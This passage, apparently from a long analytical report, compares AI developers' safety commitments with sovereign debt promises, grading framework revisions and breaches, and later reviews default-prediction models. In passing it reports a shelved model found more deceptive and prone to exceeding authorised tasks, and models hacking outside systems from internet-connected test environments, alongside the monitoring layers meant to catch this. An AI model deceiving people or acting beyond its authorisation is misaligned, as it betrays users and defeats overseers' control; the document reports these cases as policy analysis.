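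Money from the AI industry didn't protect its allies. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". However, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the industry also lost. These included candidates supported by Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The losses are therefore better evidence of the year's swing against Republicans than of voters' views on AI safety.

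A Democratic primary in New York came closer to a contest over AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters therefore had no clear chance to reject it, which makes the loss a weak warning to other legislators.

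Investors took the threat of restrictions seriously. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that US shares lost roughly $3 trillion on 5 November, two days after the election. They fell partly because investors feared that new governors would pause data-centre construction, and partly because some chip companies reported disappointing results. The effect of the threat is easier to isolate on the previous day, when the market as a whole rose but the power company Vistra fell 14 per cent and Vertiv, which supplies equipment for data centres, fell 13 per cent.

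If a leader slowed AI down, these losses would be immediate and easy to blame on the decision, while nobody would see an accident it prevented. Voters who opposed data centres objected mostly to higher electricity bills, water use, and noise or disruption near their homes. A governor could satisfy them by blocking a data centre without asking whether models trained elsewhere were safe. Fewer data centres would still limit developers' computing power, so local opposition might slow AI for reasons unrelated to the risk of catastrophe.

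No election has yet followed a major AI disaster. The anger over data centres suggests that voters can turn on the industry quickly once it harms them directly, but until then leaders can reasonably expect to lose few votes over an unsafe model.

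## When safety commitments are kept, revised or abandoned

Frontier developers are restrained mostly by their own safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test or delay AI systems under stated conditions. Anthropic published the first such framework by a company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such measures are still voluntary. A company can usually revise a promise it wrote itself, which makes it hard to say when the promise has been broken.

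### Why a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best option when made but no longer the best when it has to be carried out. A government promises repayment to get a loan, then would rather not repay once it has spent the money. An AI developer also gets the benefits of a promise early. Promising to stop at a danger limit may attract cautious researchers and customers, and may persuade legislators that they need not act. The promise restricts the developer only later, if a model reaches the limit.

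Suppose such a promise immediately brings a developer benefits worth 5. There is a 30 per cent chance that a later model will reach the limit, and the developer would then lose 12 on average by holding it back. The expected loss is 3.6, so the promise is worth making. But suppose the developer would lose only 8, in trust, by breaking it. Once a model reaches the limit, the developer has already had the benefits and is choosing between losing 12 and losing 8, so on average it does better to release the model. Staff and legislators who foresaw this would give the promise little credit from the start.

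The average hides an important difference, because holding back costs more when rivals are racing.

| Rivals' behaviour when a model reaches the limit | Chance (per cent) | Cost of holding back | Cost of breaking the promise | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hold back too | 10 | 6 | 8 | Keep the promise |
| Rivals race | 20 | 15 | 8 | Break it |

A narrower promise, to hold back only if rivals do, would be believable because the developer would always prefer to keep it. But it would protect the public less, since it would apply in only a third of the cases where a model reached the limit.

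### Excusable default

Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck argued in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) that lenders and governments already have a bargain of this narrower kind. A bond promises full payment whatever happens, but both sides understand that the government may pay less after a war or a collapse in export prices, and lenders charge for that possibility in advance. When a government defaults in visibly bad circumstances, lenders excuse the default and will lend to it again, because it has kept to the real bargain. Repudiation, which is refusing to pay without such an excuse, destroys the government's reputation. The theory fits the evidence that countries regain credit sooner if they defaulted after a natural disaster.

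An AI developer's obvious excuse for revising or abandoning a safety commitment is that a rival is racing ahead without comparable safeguards. This is a weaker excuse than a drought is for a government that defaults. Lenders can see a drought for themselves, but outsiders can't easily tell how advanced or careful a rival is, and may have to rely on the word of the developer that wants to be excused. The developer's own speed may also be why the rival is racing.

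Lenders charge a higher interest rate for the risk of an excusable default, but the public receives no compensation for the risk that a safety promise may lapse. This promise lapses when several developers are racing and the total danger is high. However, one developer's restraint achieves less in those conditions, so the public may lose less than it seems when that developer is excused from its promise.

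### A scale of breaches

Lawyers and economists have had similar trouble deciding what counts as a default. In *Sovereign Default*, a chapter for a 2018 IMF conference, Ams, Baqir and colleagues classify defaults by whether the borrower breached the debt contract and how outsiders, such as ratings agencies, judge the borrower. A technical default is a breach that outsiders consider minor, such as a late document. A contractual default is a breach that they also count as default, such as a payment more than 30 days late. In a substantive default, the borrower breaches no term but creditors still lose. In its March 2012 debt exchange, for example, Greece missed no payment and breached no contract, because it had the contracts modified first.

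The table adapts these grades to AI and adds three more.

| Grade | Example in debt | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Costly compliance | Paying in full during a slump | Holding back a model that would have earned money |
| Open revision | Agreeing new terms long before a payment is due | Publishing a looser rule long before any model reaches the old limit |
| Technical breach | Filing a document late | Finishing a safety test or report late |
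| Contractual breach | Missing a payment for more than 30 days | Releasing a model without a safeguard the written rule requires |
| Substantive breach | Imposing losses through modified contracts | Weakening a safeguard just before it would apply |
| Repudiation | Denying that the debt is owed | Declaring that a published commitment no longer counts, with no excuse |

The grades do not run strictly from less to more harmful. Rewording one safeguard could do more damage than breaking several written terms.

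Open revision needs its own category because a developer can change its framework without asking anyone the framework was meant to protect, whereas bondholders usually vote on new terms. Debt that a government issues under its own law is a closer comparison. Ams and colleagues point out that the government can change that law so that a default no longer counts as one. This makes formal default less of a risk for holders of such debt, but leaves them more exposed to changes the government makes alone. AI developers can likewise revise a commitment instead of breaking it, so anyone who counts only broken written terms will probably overestimate how reliable they are.

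### Late tests and disputed wording

Anthropic's own log of its policy records the clearest technical breaches (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set was not designed to show that the model was a specified distance below a danger threshold. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. That is certainly true of the delay, but weak tests could have missed a real danger.

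Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that rushing the tests made them worse. The same update replaced several specific requirements with more general ones. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates such frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score because the new version was vaguer and so harder to hold the company to. A fixed rule may be a poor way to test a new kind of model, but it lets outsiders see when a company has broken it.

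Google was also late with safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google had called the early release experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The delay was a technical breach if Google had done the tests on time and only the report was late.

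OpenAI may have broken a more important promise. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Less than a year later it disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across other groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount. If so, this was probably a contractual breach, though OpenAI could reply that the four years run until 2027 and that other safety work counts toward the pledge.

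The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, caused another dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards against such a model pursuing its own goals, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whether the release was a contractual breach depends on how one reads a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could later clarify in its own favour.

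### Revisions and their timing

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before it built a model that needed the current one. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. That explanation is reasonable, but under the old promise outsiders would have learned in advance what the company considered too dangerous.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets protections against the theft of more dangerous models. The standard already did not cover theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. Eight days later it applied the standard for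 the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it took effect. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog, and the protection lost may have been small, but the timing makes this a substantive breach on the scale above.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main catastrophic risks. It said it would handle the problem through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company also no longer required safety tests of specially fine-tuned versions of its models, and that its list of changes had left this out. This change is harder to excuse than the one on persuasion, which OpenAI disclosed, because readers of the company's summary would not have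 known about it.

Some revisions added protections. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to demand outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was mixed. It requires the company to disclose when it removes information from the public version of a report. But the company now has to show the complete version to only 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance could see it. Anthropic says it needs to protect sensitive information better as it grows.

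### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important revision on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

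Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Critics could reply that a safety commitment is useful for the same reason, since it binds a company before it is tempted to take the risk.

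Readers also disagreed about what Anthropic and its supporters had originally promised. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that an earlier explanation of such policies did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read into a promise to delay if necessary the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

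The earlier policy always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. From October 2024, a note said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.4 describes the earlier policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, which overstates the change made in 2026, when the exception became the general rule.

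Anthropic's change is probably best graded as an open revision made late, rather than a substantive breach. Anthropic announced it prominently and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But the company was getting close to the old limit. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the model's most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. The lateness matters because a developer that waits until it is close to a limit before loosening it has already had most of the benefit of promising to respect it.

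### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three leading frameworks let a rival's behaviour weaken the developer's own duty, but they differ in how much the developer has to prove.

| Framework | Wording | Conditions for relaxing the duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
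| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | adoption "may depend on whether such organizations" adopt similar protocols | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | None for the stricter measures, which bind Anthropic only if it has strong evidence that it leads or that its rivals are safe |

OpenAI's wording keeps the duty in place until the company has evidence against a rival, whereas Anthropic's creates a duty to delay only once the company has evidence about its competitors. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker. If a rival were perhaps six months behind and nobody outside knew how careful it was, OpenAI would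 still have to keep its full safeguards, while Anthropic would have no duty to delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

The definition of "highly capable" matters as much as these conditions. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified in July that the second test would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes, because the company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. But a company that keeps refining the definition of a limit can postpone when the limit applies without changing the promise.

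Anthropic does make it harder to use rivals' behaviour as an excuse. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about those rivals and how that knowledge affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This resembles a government opening its accounts to show creditors that its default is excusable, except that Anthropic's own directors and trustees judge the excuse.

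### Promises kept at a cost

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, it had no test for sycophancy and overrode some testers' unease. With Astra, it ran alignment tests and acted on the results, which is good evidence that its practice had improved.

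It is hard to measure how much OpenAI lost. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company seems to have lost weeks rather than months. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat for the two months to the end of November, but many other things could explain that.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them, and the company was already under scrutiny. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published the same week, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman said at the time that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".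 A developer is most likely to keep a safety promise when doing so also serves its commercial interests, so shelving this model doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

Anthropic's delay is a better test of restraint, because it was not a response to a failed model. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

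The delay may bring little benefit, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Investors did not seem alarmed. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic's shares stood about 45 per cent above the price at which the company had first sold them in November. Perhaps investors thought the delay would cost little, or that a more careful company was worth more. The share sale had also left Anthropic better able to wait than a company still looking for money.

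Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so, and its current policy apparently did not require the delay. This is some evidence that the company was still willing to pause after dropping the promise. It is also what one would expect if the company preferred to choose for itself when to pause and for how long.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that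 this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that writing these measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", while CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described its standards as voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, Basu writes, treated the work as finished.

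Outsiders can check some of the terms, such as whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. But none of the four layers specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish the audits. A company with weak controls could comply by reporting the problems to its board and working on them while still releasing models. The Accord also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer.

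Gan expects no slowdown, because the Accord limits neither speed nor the rewards for finishing first. Making the four layers compulsory would not change that. If audits made safety research more productive, labs in his model would respond by racing faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. His model does not cover how well the monitoring works, and monitoring may be where the Accord helps most. Several of the break-ins that came to light in 2026 happened because test environments had access to the internet, a fault that a second team or an auditor might well have noticed.

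Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which would make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", which suggests that it saw the request as an attempt by leading companies to keep out competitors. An exemption could have that effect, but if the government refuses one, a developer can more plausibly say that it would slow down if its rivals did too.

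### Who could punish a breach?

Lenders can punish a default quickly by refusing new loans or charging more for them, but they do not always use the powers their contracts give them. Ams and colleagues note that some holders of Venezuelan bonds took no action long after the government had defaulted on other debts, because they preferred to go on being paid. Demanding immediate repayment may also require the votes of creditors who hold at least 25 per cent of a bond. The people whom a safety commitment protects are in a weaker position than lenders, because they have no contract with the developer, no vote on its framework and no loan to withhold.

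Investors could withhold money to enforce safety promises, but they have shown little sign of doing so. Anthropic sold its shares nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The buyers may have thought the revision excusable, or may never have valued the promise. Rivals could punish a breach by abandoning their own restraint, but that would increase the danger for everyone.

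That leaves governments. The federal government can greatly harm a developer, but it has penalised Anthropic both for restricting its models and for restricting them too little. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could deter breaches if it could see the Accord's audits and publish its findings.

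Some laws already give company frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

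But the California law also lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects a model to reach a limit therefore has a legal reason to rewrite the limit first, since the law would punish a contractual breach but not a substantive one. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same gap, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

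Creditors have a partial remedy for this problem. Ratings agencies can declare a government in default even when it has broken no term of its contracts, and credit default swaps, which insure investors against default, paid out after Greece's 2012 debt exchange. The nearest equivalent in AI is the outside reviewer who publishes a judgment on Anthropic's risk reports under the company's policy. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

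## How well political information predicts default

Political conflict can contribute to default and still be a poor predictor of it. Most governments face a difficult election, a protest movement or a divided cabinet at some point, and most of them keep paying their debts. A forecaster needs to know how much more often governments default after such events than without them, and whether the danger was already apparent from the country's debts and reserves.

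### How an early warning model works

Economists study this with early warning models, which estimate each country's chance of a debt crisis over the next year or so. The inputs are figures available beforehand, such as debt payments, foreign reserves and growth. A statistical procedure uses past cases to give each input the weight that best separates countries about to have a crisis from the rest. The model adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The user picks a threshold, say 10 per cent, and treats any higher probability as an alarm.

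A lower threshold catches more crises but sets off more false alarms. The table illustrates this for 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), in which 30 governments, or 3 per cent, default.

| Threshold | Defaults caught (per cent) | Other cases that set off an alarm (per cent) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of default after an alarm (per cent) | Chance of default without one (per cent) |
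|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 30 | 27 | 291 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 80 | 15 | 24 | 146 | 14 | 0.7 |
| High | 50 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 28 | 1.6 |

With the middle threshold, the model sounds accurate, because it catches four defaults out of five. But 970 of the 1,000 cases do not end in default, and 15 per cent of 970 is about 146 false alarms, compared with 24 correct ones. The chance of default after an alarm is therefore

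(0.03 × 0.80) / (0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.15) = 0.14

The alarm raises the chance of default from 3 to 14 per cent, but about six alarms in seven are false. The same arithmetic applies to any rare event, including a dangerous AI release.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An official who only wants to watch some countries more closely can tolerate many false alarms, but false alarms do more harm if they lead lenders to cut a country off. In *Assessing Bias and Accuracy in the World Bank-IMF's Debt Sustainability Framework*, Berg, Berkes and colleagues (2014) found that the official system for poor countries predicted crises too often, even by its own measure of that harm.

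*Predicting Debt Distress in Low-Income Countries* (Graf Von Luckner, Horn and colleagues, 2024) gives error rates for a better system. It counts missed payments, large arrears and big, fast IMF loans as debt distress, and finds 90 new episodes in 1,752 country-years, or 5.1 per cent. Its best model, which has six inputs, misses 28 per cent of the episodes and gives a false alarm in 25 per cent of the other cases, so an alarm would mean about a 13 per cent chance of distress.

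They found this model by comparing 559,872 combinations of inputs. The candidates included the leader's time in office and the time left in the term, but neither appears in any of the seven models they selected as best. If leaders in poor countries generally defaulted early in a term or put off default until after an election, at least one of these inputs should have improved the predictions. A World Bank score for policies and institutions appears in all seven models, but this is weaker evidence about the role of politics, because they put the score in every model they tried and it partly rates economic management.

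These models are also better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will come. A version with only three inputs was about as accurate over five years as over one.

### Eberhardt's comparison of four theories

In *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt (2021) tested politics against three other explanations, using data on up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015. His main results cover 102 countries and 141 crises, which began in about 6 per cent of country-years. Every version of his model includes debt, growth, inflation, reserves, the US interest rate and recent banking and currency crises. He added measures for all four theories, then removed them one theory at a time.

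The table shows how well each version of the model ranks countries by risk. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher crisis probability to a random case that ended in crisis than to a random case that did not. Random guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Theory removed | What Eberhardt measured | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.83 |
| Reputation | Share of years since 1950 spent in default; years since the last default | 0.79 |
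| Punishment by creditors | Costs of trading with other countries, including the main creditors | 0.82 |
| Domestic politics | How democratic the country was; how long its regime had lasted | 0.82 |
| Spillovers from abroad | Average inflation and reserves in other countries | 0.78 |

Removing politics made the model slightly but detectably worse. The size of the effects points the same way. A typical difference in the share of years spent in default went with a change of 7.9 percentage points in the chance of a crisis, and a typical difference in other developing countries' reserves with a change of 9.7 points. For the democracy score the figure was 1.1 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. (These are slopes, so their relative size matters more than their level. A 6 per cent chance cannot fall by 7.9 points.)

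Eberhardt measures reputation by the share of years a country has spent in default. Surprisingly, countries were less likely to enter a new crisis when that share was higher. He interprets this as discipline, meaning that a government with a bad record takes more care. But his method mostly compares each country with itself at other times, and the share is always lowest before a country's first default, so some of the link may come from how he built the measure.

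The spillover result depends on the measure too. Average reserves abroad may be a proxy for other changes in the world economy, as Eberhardt acknowledges. When he instead counted defaults in other countries, the effect of spillovers fell to 2.9 points and the effect of democracy rose to 2.0, with more democratic countries at greater risk. Politics then looks less negligible, though the estimate for democracy falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

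His definition of a crisis may also hide political effects. Of the 174 crises in his full data, 113 were exceptionally large IMF loans. A leader who borrows from the IMF to keep paying bondholders has made the opposite choice from one who stops paying, but both count as the same event in his model. His main political measures describe the type of regime, so they do little to test theories about turnover and the interests of bondholders.

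Lenkoski and Aanes (2019), in *Sovereign Risk Indices and Bayesian Theory Averaging*, seem to disagree with Eberhardt. In data on 70 countries from 1975 to 2010, they found that political factors certainly belonged in a model of default, along with four other groups of causes. However, their political group contains only two variables, an index of political rights and the number of past defaults. The second is close to what Eberhardt calls reputation, so the disagreement is partly about labels.

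### Forecasting crises the model has not seen

Eberhardt's scores measure how well a model fits the crises he used to build it. A model can score well by fitting coincidences that will not recur, a problem called overfitting. Economists also choose inputs knowing which crises have happened, so even a model with few inputs benefits from hindsight.

In *Predicting Fiscal Crises*, Hellwig (2021) set a harder test by forecasting crises in 188 countries between 2001 and 2015 using only data from before each forecast. His definition of a crisis includes very high inflation and loss of access to bond markets as well as default. For advanced and emerging economies, a standard model with ten familiar inputs, including a democracy score, scored 0.70 at ranking countries. A rule of thumb that averaged each country's past crisis rate with the world's scored 0.74 on a somewhat larger set of cases. Neither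 of the two standard kinds of model he tried could reliably beat that rule.

More flexible methods did better. The most successful, a random forest, averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each of which sorts countries by a series of yes-or-no questions. When Hellwig gave these methods 748 possible inputs, the quality of governance was a more useful predictor than earlier work had recognised. *Debt Sustainability in Low-Income Countries* (Bal Gündüz, 2017) similarly lists weak protection of private property among the main influences on debt distress. Both are lasting features of a country, which may be why they are more useful predictors than the date of the next election.

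Graf Von Luckner and colleagues found that a random forest did worse than their simple model, perhaps because they had fewer countries and only 28 candidate inputs. Their test was also easier than Hellwig's, because they repeatedly held out a tenth of their cases for testing instead of forecasting later years, and they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the held-out cases. A government using their model today should expect higher error rates than those published.

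Relations with other countries may be more useful than domestic politics for predicting default, although the two scored almost the same in *The Geoeconomics of International Political Relations and Sovereign Defaults* (Silva-Buston, Valenzuela and Zer, 2024). The paper measures relations with an index of military conflicts, alliances, diplomatic missions and membership of international organisations. Countries with strong relations had a default rate of 14 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for those with weak relations. The index scored 0.84 at ranking countries by default risk, while debt scored 0.85, domestic political competition 0.85 and inflation 0.86. All four together scored only 0.88. Each model also adjusted for place and period, which may largely explain why the scores are so close.

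Their out-of-sample test is more persuasive. In forecasts of years after 1970, the index did about as well as debt and better than inflation or domestic politics. But an average default rate of 17 per cent suggests that they counted every year a country spent in default, whereas Eberhardt counted only the first. Predicting that a country will still be in default next year is much easier than predicting a new default.

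### Political risk and borrowing costs

Politics is more clearly linked to governments' borrowing costs. Ajovalasit, Consiglio and colleagues (2025), in *Is political risk a threat to sovereign debt sustainability?*, studied 46 countries from 1999 to 2021, using outside experts' monthly ratings of each country's politics on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings cover twelve subjects, including government stability, corruption and internal conflict. When a country's rating fell by ten points, its bond yields were 1.06 percentage points higher on average, after allowing for growth, inflation, debt and other influences. The effect was almost as large in rich countries as in emerging ones.

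In *Sovereign Spreads and the Political Leaning of Nations*, Cotoc, Johri and Sosa-Padilla (2021) compared long-run averages for 56 countries between 1975 and 2020. They estimate that a country always governed by the left would pay a spread 1.6 to 2.4 points higher than one never governed by it. Ecuador had left-wing governments 87 per cent of the time and Turkey 20 per cent, which would imply a gap of 1.1 to 1.6 points between their spreads. But the share of time under the left explains only 4 per cent of the differences in spreads on its own. Countries that elect the left more often may also differ in other ways that matter to lenders, such as inequality, and forecasters can't use a 45-year average to identify which years are dangerous.

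News helps to predict spreads, the price of insurance against default, one day ahead. *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* (2025) reports that adding political indicators drawn from the news cut errors by 15 to 19 per cent in the more flexible models. But spreads can move every day in a country that never defaults, so this result does not show that news predicts default itself.

A political variable can matter for spreads but hardly change a default forecast. Suppose investors expect to lose 40 per cent of their money if a government defaults. If the extra 1.06 points of spread that Ajovalasit and colleagues found were entirely compensation for expected defaults, the yearly chance of default would have risen by about 2.7 points, perhaps from 3 to 5.7 per cent. The extra spread is expensive for a government with a large debt, but a 5.7 per cent chance of default would not trigger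 an alarm set at 10 per cent. A researcher would also need many country-years of data to detect the increase, which amounts to fewer than three extra defaults per hundred country-years.

The true rise is probably smaller still, because investors also demand payment for bearing uncertainty. Zhang (2003), in *What Did the Credit Market Expect of Argentina Default?*, used the prices of credit default swaps to separate this premium from the probability of default. The probability implied by those prices was always higher than Zhang's estimate of the actual probability, and the gap changed with credit conditions in the United States as well as in Argentina. Political news can therefore raise the spread by making investors more nervous, even if default is no more likely. It can also raise the spread by making them expect a harsher settlement, and so a larger loss if default occurs.

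In other cases politics does make default more likely, but adding political information to a model that already includes debt and reserves does little to improve its predictions. If a weak government borrows too much, for example, the danger will show up in the debt figures whether or not the model includes any information about the government. Warnings can also prevent the defaults they predict, because alarmed ministers may cut spending or the IMF may decide to lend when spreads rise. According to Ajovalasit and colleagues, Britain's political rating fell by almost two standard deviations around the Brexit vote and France's by three after its snap election in 2024, but neither country defaulted.

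### What markets expected of Argentina, Greece and Ecuador

Market prices respond to political news within hours, so they can show its effect more clearly than yearly data. In March 2001, nine months before Argentina's default, Domingo Cavallo became economy minister and announced smaller spending cuts than investors had expected. The yearly cost of insuring Argentine debt rose from about 8.5 to 10.5 per cent of the sum insured, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentinian Credit Default Swaps Widen*. If investors expected to lose 60 per cent in a default, the implied chance of one within a year rose from about 14 to 17.5 per cent. Investors had therefore priced in most of the risk before Cavallo took office. They were right to worry about a default, but it came despite severe cuts that Cavallo made in July.

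Market prices signalled default risk more strongly before Argentina's next crisis. The table combines figures from the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's debt market pummelled as election stokes default fears* (2019) and Bloomberg's *Argentina Default Risk Jumps After Macri's Landslide Loss* (2019). The last column converts each five-year probability into a constant yearly probability.

| Date | Implied chance of default within five years (per cent) | Equivalent chance per year (per cent) |
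|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 22.7 | 5 |
| April 2019 | Just over 50 | About 13 |
| 12 August 2019 | 75 | 24 |

The last figure dates from the day after Mauricio Macri's unexpectedly heavy defeat in a primary vote, so politics almost certainly caused the jump. The peso also collapsed that day, making dollar debts harder to pay, so the vote reduced Argentina's ability to pay as well as its expected willingness. Within three weeks Macri's own government had delayed payments on short-term debt, and Standard & Poor's briefly declared a selective default. His successor's government missed a bond payment the following May. A model using yearly economic data would have left out the vote. Political news was useful here partly because the country was already in serious trouble.

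Markets did worse with Greece. Bond yields there implied almost no risk before 2008, and by the time they implied an even chance of default, European leaders had been discussing losses for bondholders for months. Investors who sold Ecuador's bonds around the time Correa took office were right that he would default, but he kept paying for so long that their warning would have counted as a false alarm if scored over one year.

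### The governments that repaid

Historians usually look for the politics of a default after it has happened, and they nearly always find some. Governments that faced the same pressures but paid their debts get much less attention. The invented figures below show how misleading it can be to select cases by their outcome.

| Government's position | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
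| Likely to lose office | 30 | 570 | 5 |
| Secure | 10 | 390 | 2.5 |

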